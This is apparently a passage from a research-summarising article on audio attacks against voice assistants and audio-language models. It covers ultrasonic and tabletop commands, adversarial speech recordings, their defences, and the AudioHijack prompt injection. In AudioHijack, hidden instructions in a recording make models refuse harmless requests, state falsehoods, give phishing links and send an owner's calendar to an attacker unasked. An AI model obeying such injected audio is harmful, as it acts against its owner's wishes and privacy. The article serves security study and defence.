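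The iPhone 6 Plus was also bad at picking up its owner's voice, which is a reason not to build other phones the same way. When a loudspeaker 30 cm away played a request as quietly as soft speech, the phone woke 45% of the time and never recognised the command that followed. The iPhone X and XR recognised every command. The researchers suspect that Apple moved to more sensitive amplifiers because of this poor recognition of quiet speech. Filtering out ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier is another option, but Ning and colleagues say that changing commercial microphones or adding external filters is difficult in practice.

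Unlike true ultrasound, near-ultrasound lies below 22 kHz, so it can remain in the recording alongside the command it produced and make the attack detectable. Xia and colleagues' detector squares the part of the recording above 16 kHz and checks whether the result matches the speech below it. In a simulation, it separated 200 attacks from 100 genuine wake words without error. The test used one model of phone, and the human speaker was always 5 cm away. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The detector also needs a recording that keeps the high frequencies, but the Siri wake-word detector that Apple described in 2017 kept nothing above 8 kHz.

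The team claims that NUIT evades older detectors, such as LipRead, that look for distortion below 50 Hz. The mathematics supports only part of this claim. Sending one copy of the voice changes the distortion from v² to v² + w², where w is the voice with each of its frequencies shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The two squares cancel at the sums of the voice's frequencies but reinforce at the differences. The energy below 50 Hz comes from the differences, so it should increase. The paper's evidence that this energy disappears is an example recording of "Hey Siri". Testing LipRead against NUIT would show whether the attack evades it.

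### Through the table

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *SurfingAttack*, attached a piezoelectric disc costing about $5 to the underside of a table. The disc changes shape when a voltage is applied, which sends bending waves through the tabletop in every direction. The waves pass through the body of a phone to its microphone, which turns them into speech as it does with airborne ultrasound. To confirm the route, the team blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape, and found that a command sent through the air failed but one sent through the table still worked.

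The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones, 11 running Google Assistant and four running Siri. It failed on a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, which both have curved backs. The team installed the same operating system on the Note 10+ and a Xiaomi Mi 8, and the attack worked only on the Xiaomi, so the phone's body is a more likely explanation than its software. The attack did not reach the microphones of an Amazon Echo or a Google Home. Yan and colleagues think that too much energy was lost between the table and the smart speaker, and that a stronger signal might get through.

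They also made the attack work in both directions by hiding a microphone under the table. The first command turned down the phone's volume, and the hidden microphone recorded the replies. In a quiet room, the replies faded into the background noise at about 50 cm on low volume settings and 25 cm on the lowest. They used this setup to make a phone read out a passcode that had arrived by text message. They also used it to call a friend of the owner from the phone and ask for a door code in a synthetic copy of the owner's voice. Five volunteers who weren't looking at their screens noticed nothing, but that is a small sample and all five were from the lab.

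A solid tabletop also distorts the command because different frequencies travel through it at different speeds. In 2025 *SUAD* presented an attack that corrects for this. Microphones under the table locate the phone from the sound of it being put down. A model then generates the command in an imitation of the owner's voice and alters it in advance to offset most of the table's distortion. The model was trained on recordings made through the same materials used in its tests, so its performance on an unfamiliar table is uncertain.

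The team tested six phones, from a Galaxy S6 to a Galaxy S24 and a Huawei Mate X6. The median success rate was at least 89.8% for waking the assistant and 82.8% for commands. The team's own version of SurfingAttack woke the same phones no more than 74% of the time.

The table below gives the reach of each attack in centimetres. A plus sign means the attack still worked at the far end of the tabletop. The last two columns, from the SUAD team, give the distance at which the success rate fell to half.

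| Tabletop | SurfingAttack, original tests | SurfingAttack, repeated in 2025 | SUAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 910+ | not reported | not reported |
| Steel | 95+ | 49 | 121 |
| Glass | 85+ | 95 | 145 |
| Wood | not reported | 110 | 158 |
| Fibreboard (MDF) | 42 to 47 | 45 | 113 |
| Plastic | failed | 55 | 127 |

The two sets of SurfingAttack results disagree on steel and plastic, presumably because the teams used different tables and equipment, so the last two columns are the fairer comparison. The 9-metre result on aluminium overstates the threat because it came from a thin strip 15 cm wide, where the waves had little room to spread sideways and weaken as they would on a real tabletop.

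Thickness may matter more than length in an ordinary home. On a wooden board 1 cm thick, SUAD's stronger signal worked 84% of the time. At 2 cm, a common thickness for a desk, it worked about 33% of the time.

In a SciTechDaily article, Ning Zhang, one of SurfingAttack's creators, advises people to put their phones on a tablecloth. In his team's tests, a two-layer cloth with a non-woven backing stopped every command, but a thin polyester one let 95% through. Phone cases made little difference.

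### Jamming the command

As a defence, SUAD plays an interfering signal at about 18 kHz through the phone's own loudspeaker. Without an attack, the signal stays above the range of speech and does not affect the assistant. An attack adds a strong carrier, which the microphone's distortion mixes with the interfering signal. This shifts the interference down into the range of speech, where it garbles the hidden command.

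The defense succeeded over 98% of the time in tests against SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack at 50 cm. Unlike a detector, it can stop a command without switching off the microphone. However, the interference it produces falls at the difference between its 18 kHz signal and the attack's carrier frequency. For a 40 kHz carrier, that would be 22 kHz, well outside the range of speech. The team reports that protection improved slightly at higher carrier frequencies, which this mechanism does not explain, so the result needs independent testing. Some children would also hear the 18 kHz signal.

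### What each route asks of an attacker

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the owner might notice | What the owner could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device's own loudspeaker | An app, page or file that the victim plays at high volume, and a command lasting about a second or less | Sound cutting out as the assistant wakes, and usually a spoken reply | Lower the volume or use headphones |
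| Another loudspeaker nearby | The same kind of file, playing on a capable loudspeaker within range | The target's screen or light coming on | Move the target farther away or lower the loudspeaker's volume |
| A tabletop | A chance to hide equipment under the table, and a phone lying on top | The equipment, or the phone's screen coming on | Lock the phone and turn off the assistant on the lock screen |

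A tabletop attack suits someone who has chosen a particular victim and can get into the room beforehand. One video could carry near-ultrasound commands into many homes, but phones that use voice matching would require a different recording for each owner. Smart speakers that respond to anyone are therefore easier targets for a mass attack, and the television tests suggest that some are within range.

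## Commands hidden in speech and music: attacks on speech recognisers

The ultrasonic and near-ultrasonic attacks hid a spoken command from people, but researchers have also hidden commands in sound that people can hear. A listener hears a burst of noise, an unrelated sentence or a pop song, but the speech recogniser transcribes it as the attacker's command.

### Commands that sound like noise

A speech recogniser typically cuts a recording into slices of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each slice to a short list of numbers, called features, which describe the strongest frequencies. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, converted spoken commands into features and then back into sound. This removed details that people rely on to understand speech but kept most of what the recogniser needed. The team did not need to know how the recogniser worked inside, because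 they adjusted the conversion by trial and error until they could no longer make out the command themselves but a phone still accepted it.

The researchers played three commands from a loudspeaker about 3 metres from two phones running Google's recogniser, while recorded background noise played. The disguise worked best for "OK Google", which the phones recognised 95% of the time, while only 22% of the transcripts written by online listeners had the right meaning. For "Turn on airplane mode" the figures were 45% and 24%. The disguise failed for "Call 911", which the phones recognised 40% of the time and the listeners understood 94% of the time. The researchers had thought this recording was unintelligible, and they warn that someone who already knows a hidden command is a poor judge of how well it is hidden. Beyond 3.5 metres the phones detected no speech.

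A second attack used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. Ordinary speech may hold each sound for a dozen short slices of audio. The team used as few as four, which Sphinx could still recognise but people could not follow. To make the command work through a loudspeaker, they played each slice, recorded it, corrected the calculation and repeated this 50 times. One command took 32 hours to make. Sphinx then recognised it in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away in a quiet room. Only one of 377 transcripts from listeners had the right meaning. When the team placed a disguised command between two spoken sentences, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. An owner would probably notice such a noise but not realise that it was a command.

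### Changing the transcript of an ordinary recording

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, carried out a white-box attack on Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural-network recogniser. They slightly altered ordinary recordings of speech so that the recogniser would output any text they chose.

DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames a second. For each frame it assigns a probability to every letter, to a space and to a blank that stands for no letter. To get text from a sequence of these symbols, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With the blank written as ε, the sequence "a a b ε ε b" becomes "abb".

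Different sequences can produce the same text. With three frames, five of them produce the word "no": nno, noo, εno, nεo and noε. The probability of one sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, and the probability of "no" is the sum over all five sequences. For any recording x and text t,

Pr(t | x) = Σ (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)

where the sum runs over every sequence that reduces to t, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of that sequence's symbols in frames 1 to n. The transcription loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

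ℓ(x, t) = −log Pr(t | x)

The loss is close to 0 when t is almost certain and grows as t becomes less likely. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.7, and a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9. Engineers train recognisers by adjusting the model to reduce this loss on a fixed set of recordings, until the correct text becomes likely. Carlini and Wagner instead left the model unchanged and adjusted the recording until their own text became the most likely.

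They searched for a change δ that would

minimise |δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ no higher than τ

Here δ is a list of numbers, one to add to each of the recording's 16,000 measurements per second. The term |δ|² is the sum of their squares, so it rises as the change gets louder, and the loss rises as the target text becomes less likely. The constant c sets how much extra loudness the program accepts for a given fall in the loss. At each step, the program calculates how a small change in each number would affect the total, then adjusts them all to lower it. When DeepSpeech outputs the target text, the program lowers the ceiling τ and continues until it can find no quieter solution. Processing one recording took about an hour on a single graphics card.

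Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong texts for each. All 1,000 attempts succeeded, and a single misspelling would have counted as a failure. The average distortion was −31 dB, by a measure that compares the highest peak of the change with the highest peak of the recording:

distortion = 20 · log₁₀(peak of δ / peak of x)

The multiplier is 20 because the formula compares amplitudes, and power grows with the square of amplitude. Solving for the ratio gives 10^(−31/20), or about 0.028, so the change peaked at 2.8% of the original amplitude. For 95% of the recordings, the figure was between about 0.6% and 18%.

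A change of 2.8% could still be audible in a pause, when no speech covers it. In a later listening test by another team, 66% of people said recordings made by this method contained background noise, compared with 19% for the originals.

Carlini and Wagner could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, with distortion averaging 10% of the music's amplitude. Making it ignore speech was easier and took less than 0.6%. They also reduced the distortion for ordinary targets to 1.3% by using a different loss function, which stops rewarding changes to letters that are already right. This version guaranteed the target text only when DeepSpeech used its simplest decoding method, picking the most likely symbol in each frame.

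### Hiding the change under louder sounds

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression relies on this effect, which is called masking. An attacker can use it to put the change where the original sound will cover it.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, added masking to the optimisation. For each short stretch of a recording, they calculated a threshold at every frequency below which a person should hear nothing extra. They then replaced the penalty on overall loudness with a penalty on audible loudness:

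masking penalty = average over frequencies of max(level of δ − threshold, 0)

The optimisation does not penalise any part of the change that stays under the threshold, however much energy that part has. Optimising for this from the start was difficult, so the team first found a small change that worked and then adjusted it to fall under the thresholds.

The researchers attacked Lingvo, a modern recogniser at the time, with full access to the model. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 attack recordings as exactly the chosen sentence, but only 59% of the original recordings without an error. In the listening test mentioned above, 23% of people reported noise in the masked recordings, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 19% for clean speech. People who compared the two versions directly picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but a victim would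 rarely have the original to compare.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues had already used masking against Kaldi, an open-source toolkit for building recognisers, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). The attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases and needed less than two minutes of computing for ten seconds of audio. Twenty-two listeners transcribed the altered sentences as accurately as the originals, and none detected the hidden text. The team also partly reverse-engineered the software of an Amazon Echo and found signs that it used Kaldi. They did not attack the Echo, and they fed every recording to the recogniser as a file.

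### From a file to a room

None of Carlini and Wagner's recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker. They optimised for the faintest change that would produce the target text, so the recogniser rates that text only slightly more likely than the alternatives, and a small disturbance can reverse the order. Even random noise too faint to affect the transcript of normal speech made the attack fail.

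A room disturbs the sound much more. The microphone picks up the direct sound followed by reflections from walls and furniture, each delayed and weakened. If h(k) is the strength of the sound that arrives k measurements late, the recorded signal at time n is

h(0)·x(n) + h(1)·x(n−1) + h(2)·x(n−2) + …

Sound travels about 2 cm between measurements taken 16,000 times a second, so moving a phone even slightly along a table changes the recorded pattern. People and recognisers can still understand normal speech despite these changes, but echoes can disrupt a finely calculated alteration by mixing it with delayed copies of itself.

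Qin and colleagues therefore trained their recordings on simulated rooms. At each step, the program drew a random room, calculated its echoes and adjusted the recording to lower the loss for the sound as it would reach the microphone. A change that works in many rooms has to be stronger than one that only has to work when the file is fed directly to the recogniser. The team used 1,000 simulated rooms for training and another 100 for testing. The recordings produced the exact target sentence in 63 to 65% of tests without masking and about 50% with it. Their earlier recordings, made without simulated rooms, never succeeded in this test. The stronger changes were audible, and 83% of listeners reported noise even in the masked version. The researchers acknowledged that the recordings did not fully work when played over the air.

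Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, tested their attack in real rooms. They trained recordings against Kaldi with simulated rooms, then played each one five times in a laboratory with the loudspeaker about 3 metres from the microphone. Under the best conditions, Kaldi transcribed 5 of 20 recordings exactly as intended. When the team increased the echo in the laboratory, either none or 2 of 20 worked, depending on how much of the echo the training had simulated. With masking, at most 2 of 20 worked, even in the less echoing room.

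In a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, between 1 and 2 of 20 recordings worked. One worked with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open. Schönherr and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one working recording, and so can make a batch and keep the most robust ones. The attacker would still need a way to identify a working recording, preferably without testing the whole batch on the victim's assistant.

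In the *Imperio* paper's tests, recordings made for rooms in general seem to have worked about as well as recordings made for the laboratory itself, so an attacker doesn't need to visit the victim's home to measure the room. Each method produced 6 successful recordings out of 60 across speech, music and birdsong, where the paper defines success as an exact transcript. The paper claims that an attacker does better without knowing the room, because the general recordings produced fewer wrong words.

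### Songs as carriers

In *CommanderSong* (2018), Yuan, Chen and colleagues hid commands in songs. They took a simpler approach to playback, adding random noise during the optimisation so that the songs would work with different loudspeakers and microphones. They had full access to the Kaldi model but knew of no commercial assistant that used it, so they tested the attack by recording the songs on an iPhone and passing the recordings to Kaldi.

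When the team supplied the songs as files, Kaldi recognised every word of all 12 commands. The change to each song had between 1% and 4% of the song's power, which is up to 20% of its amplitude. Over the air, at 1.5 metres in a meeting room, Kaldi recognised 60% to 96% of the words, depending on the loudspeaker and the command. One of the two commands played over the air was 12 words long and told the phone to call a nine-digit number. If each word had an independent 96% chance of being recognised, Kaldi would get the whole command right about 61% of the time. At 60% per word, it would almost never do so.

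The over-the-air songs also contained a lot of added sound, with about 70% of the power of the music. In a survey, 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal, though many blamed the loudspeaker or a radio. Nobody identified any words of the hidden commands. A listener might therefore mistake the attack for poor sound quality.

The team tried the songs on products from iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech technology company. Its dictation app recognised "open the door" and "good night" every time but never "airplane mode on". "Open the door" also worked when the team played it from a YouTube video half a metre from the phone or sent it to a radio through a small FM transmitter. In these tests the app only displayed the words as text on the screen.

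In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked commercial assistants without access to their models. They designed the songs using a small local model, built to imitate the target, and a more advanced recogniser unrelated to the target. According to the project's website, the attack worked on Google Home, Google Assistant, Siri, Amazon Echo and Cortana, as well as on speech services from Google, IBM and Microsoft. The researchers also warn there that people understand the hidden commands more easily once they know the words, the same problem that misled the "Call 911" team.

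*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) puts the success rate of *Devil's Whisper* at about 50% for audio files and below 100% over the air. The attack needed about 1,500 queries, while an earlier black-box attack needed about 300,000 and succeeded less than 40% of the time. According to the same paper, *Devil's Whisper* also used the confidence score that a speech service returns with its transcript. Smart speakers do not normally give users this score.

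The table gives the main results, by each team's own measure of success:

| Study | Recogniser and access | Playback | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2016 | Google's, black-box | Loudspeaker at 3 m | 60% of disguised commands |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2016 | CMU Sphinx, white-box | Loudspeaker at 0.5 m | 82 of 100 plays of one command |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | DeepSpeech, white-box | File only | 1,000 of 1,000 exact texts |
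| Schönherr and colleagues, 2018 | Kaldi, white-box | File only | Up to 98% exact texts |
| Qin and colleagues, 2019 | Lingvo, white-box | Simulated rooms | About 50% exact texts with masking |
| Schönherr and colleagues, 2019 | Kaldi, white-box | Real rooms | 0 to 5 of 20 recordings |
| *CommanderSong*, 2018 | Kaldi, white-box | Loudspeaker at 1.5 m | 60 to 96% of words |
| Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020 | Commercial systems, black-box | File, and loudspeaker at up to 2 m | About 50% by file, below 100% over the air |

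### The dispute over transfer

All of these methods except *Devil's Whisper* and the first attack in *Hidden Voice Commands* required knowledge of the target's internal details. Amazon and Apple keep those details secret for their recognisers, so an attacker would have to rely on transfer. Carlini and Wagner left open whether that would work.

Abdullah and colleagues (2020), in *The Faults in our ASRs*, argued that audio made to fool one speech recogniser usually would not fool another, and that white-box attacks therefore posed little threat to Alexa or Siri. They reviewed published attacks and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Of ten attacks based on direct optimisation, eight came from teams that had not tested transfer and expected it to fail. The other two were *CommanderSong* and *Devil's Whisper*. *CommanderSong*'s songs worked on iFLYTEK's products but all failed on DeepSpeech.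 Its creators could fool both Kaldi and DeepSpeech with one file, but only by also running Carlini and Wagner's optimisation against DeepSpeech, so they needed access to both models.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) responds directly, rejecting the idea that recognisers are inherently resistant to transfer. It reports transferring an attack from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's commercial recogniser, and the researchers released recordings and demonstrations as evidence. It attributes most failures to recordings that contain only weak features of the target phrase. The demonstrations show that transfer is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens.

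If this explanation is right, there is a trade-off between stealth and transfer. Different recognisers all have to recognise normal speech, so a recording with stronger features of the command should work on more of them, but people should also find it easier to understand. *CommanderSong* provides some evidence for this. Songs that the team prepared for more noise sounded less like the original music and more like the spoken command. When the team used silence instead of a song, the result was so close to the command that anyone could notice it.

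An attacker can avoid depending on transfer by querying the real target. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* presents Occam, an attack of this kind that needs only the target's final answer, not a confidence score. The researchers report 100% success against online speech and speaker-recognition services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Tencent. The changes to the audio had about 4% of the power of the original sound. These results weaken the argument that keeping a model secret makes it safe, at least for services that accept files and answer many queries. But an attack can stop working when a company updates its model, as the *Devil's Whisper* team found with some of their recordings.

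### Checking the sound before acting on it

These recordings are fragile, which makes them hard to use in a room but can also help defenders detect them. *WaveGuard*, a defence that Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues published in 2021, changes the incoming sound in ways that should keep normal speech intelligible. It might round the sound measurements more coarsely, lower the measurement rate and then restore it, or rebuild the sound from a compact description of the voice. The recogniser transcribes both the original and the changed version, and WaveGuard counts the characters that differ. Normal speech should produce nearly the same text both times, but an adversarial recording is likely to lose its hidden command, so WaveGuard flags any recording whose two transcripts differ greatly.

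An attacker who knows about the check can include it in the optimisation, just as Qin's team included the echoes of a room. Carlini and Wagner had already done this for two kinds of disturbance. The distortion had to rise by about 10 dB for a recording to survive random noise, and by about 15 dB for it to survive MP3 compression. Their average distortion of 2.8% of the original amplitude would then become roughly 9% and 16%. A simple check may therefore make an attack louder without stopping it. *WaveGuard* reports that its defence resisted attackers who knew everything about it when it rebuilt the sound from a description based on human hearing.

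False alarms could be as much of a nuisance here as with the ultrasound detectors, because noise from a running tap could make a genuine request produce two different transcripts.

Abdullah and colleagues consider a defence strong if it resists an informed attacker. Of the five defences in their 2020 comparison, they list only one as effective against such an attacker. They are also sceptical of adversarial training, which uses attack recordings as training data in the hope that the recogniser will learn to resist them. They argue that this training can reduce accuracy on genuine speech, which would make companies reluctant to use it.

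*Hidden Voice Commands* also examined defences outside the recogniser, including a beep when the device accepts a command and a spoken challenge the user must answer. A beep helps only if the owner notices it and can still undo the action. A challenge doesn't depend on detecting traces of an attack in the sound, but it slows down every protected command.

### Whisper in 2025 and 2026

The recognisers in the studies above are now several generations old. In more recent work, researchers have often tested Whisper, which OpenAI released publicly, so white-box access is easy.

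*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) examines a short sound that makes Whisper end its transcript too early by triggering the marker it normally writes when it has finished. An attacker can reuse the same sound with different recordings, whereas Carlini and Wagner had to calculate a new change for each one. The researchers found that, for the smaller Whisper models, they could make the sound less audible and keep most of its effect. In an assistant, an attack like this could block a request or cut off its end, so "Turn on the heating for an hour" might lose its time limit.

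*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tests whether recordings made to fool one speech recogniser also fool others. The attack changes the features that a neural network extracts from speech, then uses a second network to turn them back into sound. Recordings built using Whisper-small produced an error rate of 53% on the much larger Whisper-large, or roughly one wrong, missing or extra word for every two words spoken. They also worked on recognisers outside the Whisper family, and remained effective against adversarial training and defences that clean or alter the sound before transcription. By automatic measures, the sound quality did not become noticeably worse, but such measures are no substitute for a listening test.

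This is stronger evidence for transfer than the 2021 demonstrations, but the task is easier because any mistake counts towards the 53%, whereas a false command has to contain particular words. Both Whisper studies measure damage to the transcript, so they show how an attacker might prevent an assistant from understanding its owner, but not that a recording played across a room can make Whisper output a chosen command.

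## AudioHijack: hidden instructions for audio-language models

An attacker who fools a speech recogniser gets a false transcript, but one who fools an audio-language model may also trigger tool calls, which some of these models can make without producing a transcript that anyone could check. Chen and colleagues presented AudioHijack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. It hides an instruction in a recording that somebody else will give to such a model.

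A typical victim asks an assistant to summarise a meeting or identify a song. The model receives the recording and the request together. The attacker controls only the recording and does not know what the victim will ask, or whether the request will be typed or spoken. The researchers suggest that the victim might upload the recording, a participant in an online meeting might send altered sound to an AI note-taker, or an agent might fetch the recording from a web page or a message without the agent's owner noticing.

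Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and wants an answer that the model was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model's reply may break no safety rule. Sending an email, for example, is normal for an assistant, and the harm comes from doing it when the owner never asked.

### Making the model write the instruction

Chen and colleagues rejected the simplest approach, mixing a quiet spoken command into the recording, because a listener might hear the command and because some audio-language models do not follow spoken instructions. They instead used the adversarial optimisation described in the previous section, but their target was wording they chose for the model's reply, rather than a transcript as in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

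A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier words. If the altered sound makes the model begin by agreeing to email the owner's calendar to a stranger, the most likely continuation is a tool call that sends the email. In other tests, the altered sound was meant to make the model produce the tool call directly.

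Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated the idea in 2023 with a few examples on two models, but a listener could hear their changes. Chen's team had to solve three problems to make it work on many models, with any request and without obvious noise.

### Audio tokens block the calculation

The optimisation depends on working out how a small change in the sound would affect the model's output. Some models replace each short piece of sound with the nearest entry from a fixed list, called an audio token, which makes this effect impossible to calculate directly.

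Suppose the list has only two entries, at 0 and 1 on a line, and a piece of sound lies at 0.30. If the attacker moves the sound to 0.31, the nearest entry is still 0, so the output does not change and doesn't show whether the move helped. The output stays at 0 until the sound passes 0.5, then jumps to 1.

The researchers replaced the hard choice with a set of weights while calculating the direction of the next change. In simplified form, the weight of entry k is

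e^(−d_k) / Σ e^(−d_j)

where d_k is the distance from the sound to entry k and the sum runs over all the entries. At 0.30, the entry at 1 has a weight of 40.1%. At 0.31 its weight is 40.6%. The small rise tells the program which way to move. The real method also adds randomness to the choice. When the program tests the altered recording, it goes back to picking a single entry, so the result reflects how the model actually runs.

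### The user's request competes for attention

A recording made to work with one user request often fails with another. To see why, Chen and colleagues examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier part of the input contributes to the next piece of the reply. The altered audio received more attention in successful attacks than in failed ones, where the user's request drew attention away from it.

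The team addressed this in two ways. They optimised each recording against 100 different requests, so that it could not depend on the wording of any one of them. They also added a penalty that applies whenever attention to the audio falls below a chosen floor:

attention penalty = max(floor − attention to the audio, 0)

The penalty is zero once the audio gets enough attention, so the program has no reason to push it any higher.

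Tests on one model, Voxtral-Mini, separated the effect of the attention penalty from that of using many requests to make a recording. Recordings made for a single request worked on new requests between 18% and 65% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour. Recordings made for many requests worked more than 77% of the time. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points to the success rate of single-request recordings but only 1 to 14 points for the others, so using varied requests probably accounts for most of the improvement. Twenty requests were enough to keep success above 64% for every misbehaviour.

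### A change that resembles room echo

Controlling a whole reply takes a larger, and therefore more audible, change to the sound than causing one wrong word. Noise added to the recording sounds something like an electronic hiss. The team did not use masking, which hides changes under louder sounds, because earlier work had shown that simple filters can remove changes hidden this way.

AudioHijack instead disguises the change as room echo, which had spoiled earlier attackers' recordings. It cuts the recording into short pieces and calculates a separate pattern of echoes for each. The calculation starts from the measured echo of a real room and penalises results that stray too far from it.

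The echo method's change to speech was 29.3 dB below the recording, or about 0.1% of its power. For the better of two methods that only added noise, the change was 22.2 dB below, or 0.6%. On a standard automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, the echo method scored 3.16 and the noise method 2.23. Music hid the change best, probably because most music already contains some echo.

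These figures slightly overstate how well the attack is hidden. For the echo method, the researchers compared each altered recording with a version that already had ordinary room echo, so the echo did not count as a change. The paper's title calls the attack imperceptible, but the researchers tested this only with automatic measures, not with listeners. Someone who knows the original recording might notice that the altered version sounds as if it came from a different room, but a victim hearing an unfamiliar podcast would have nothing to compare it with.

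### Thirteen models and one exception

The researchers tested 13 models with public parameters, including Qwen2-Audio, GLM-4-Voice, Phi-4-Multimodal and Kimi-Audio. Three use audio tokens, nine use continuous acoustic features and one uses both. The models are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters each.

The team tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming that the audio is empty or that the model cannot hear it
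- refusing a harmless request
- stating something false
- giving the user a phishing link
- adopting a persona, such as a pirate
- making a tool call that the user did not ask for

For the first five, the team wrote ten target replies and tested each on all 13 models with 100 requests not used in the optimisation, for a total of 13,000 attempts. Most of the recordings were 15 seconds long. Three commercial language models judged whether each reply showed the intended misbehaviour. The judges were needed because a model can produce the attacker's words and then retract them. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, for example, sometimes stated the false fact and corrected it in the next sentence.

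Chen and colleagues report average success rates of 79% to 96%. Averages for the five misbehaviours that did not involve tools ranged from 84% to 94%. The 79% and 96% figures match averages from the tool tests, which covered only three models.

Attacks on SpeechGPT succeeded much less often than attacks on the other models, at rates of 15% to 42%. The researchers attribute this to its list of only 1,000 audio tokens. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio have more than 16,300 each, which gives an attacker finer control over what the model receives. The explanation is plausible, but the three models differ in other ways, and nobody has tested it by changing the size of the list in a single model. A shorter list might also discard detail that the model needs to understand its user.

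The attack worked less often in longer recordings. On Gemma-3n, the smallest model, altering 15 seconds of audio made the model claim to hear nothing in 97% of attempts with a one-minute clip, but in only 58% with a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds raised the success rate for the ten-minute clip to 89%. So an attacker would not have to alter a whole podcast, although this test used one of the easiest misbehaviours to trigger and no clip longer than ten minutes.

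### From a sentence to a sent email

Three of the models, Ultravox, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, can use tools. The researchers gave them web search, file download, a calendar and email. In the hardest task, the model had to list the owner's calendar entries and then email them to the attacker.

An attempt could fail at three points, so the team multiplied three proportions:

success = P(tool called) × P(correct syntax, if called) × P(correct action, if the syntax was correct)

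For Voxtral-Mini on the calendar task, the result was

0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.59

The attacker's sentence appeared in Voxtral-Mini's reply in 89% of attempts, but the model called the tools in only 63%. In the failed attempts, it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. Ultravox reached 95% on the same task, and Phi-4-Multimodal reached 83%.

The table gives the success rates for all the tool tests. "Call" means the target was the tool call itself, and "sentence" means the target was a sentence agreeing to do the task.

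| Task | Target | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Call | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Web search | Sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| File download | Call | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| File download | Sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Calendar, then email | Sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The calendar task has no "call" version because the email has to contain whatever the calendar returns, which the attacker cannot know in advance. The attacker therefore has to rely on the model to send the email by itself, and the model may instead stop and output a question for the user.

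### Tests on Microsoft and Mistral services

The attack needs a model's parameters, so Chen and colleagues made recordings using the public versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. They then sent the recordings to commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI, without knowing exactly how those services present tools to the model.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral-Mini | Mistral Voxtral-Small |
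|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing a request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Giving a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Unauthorised tool use | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two columns show attacks on a hosted version of a model that the team already had. The third shows a harder test on Voxtral-Small, which handles sound with the same component as Voxtral-Mini but has a language model with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. Tool misuse still worked in 41% of attempts, but phishing fell to 14%, since a link is useless if the model gets one character wrong.

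An attacker starting from scratch would probably do somewhat worse than these figures suggest, because the researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on their local copies. The results also come from closely related models. The dispute over transfer between speech recognisers was about models built by different companies, and AudioHijack does not settle it for audio-language models. The researchers describe transfer between model families as insufficient. They did not test Alexa, Siri, Gemini or ChatGPT.

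The researchers reported the weakness to Microsoft and Mistral before publication. According to Futurism, a technology news site, Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Microsoft thanked the researchers and pointed out that they had tested the model directly, whereas products usually place it inside an application where developers can add protections. That description of the tests is accurate, and Microsoft did not dispute the results in its statement. However, safety then depends on each developer adding those protections.

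### What the press got wrong

Futurism's article opens with a scenario in which "inaudible sounds" hidden in a YouTube video or podcast playing in the background take over a smart speaker or a phone's assistant and give criminals access to the owner's photos and bank accounts. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with a summary labelled as AI-generated, repeats the claims about inaudible signals and smart speakers. In Poland, Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją* attributes the attack to "malicious frequencies" that humans cannot hear.

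Unlike DolphinAttack, which relies on ultrasound, AudioHijack uses no special frequencies. A person can hear the altered recording but might not notice that its slight echo did not come from a room. A microphone that blocks ultrasound would therefore do nothing to defend against AudioHijack.

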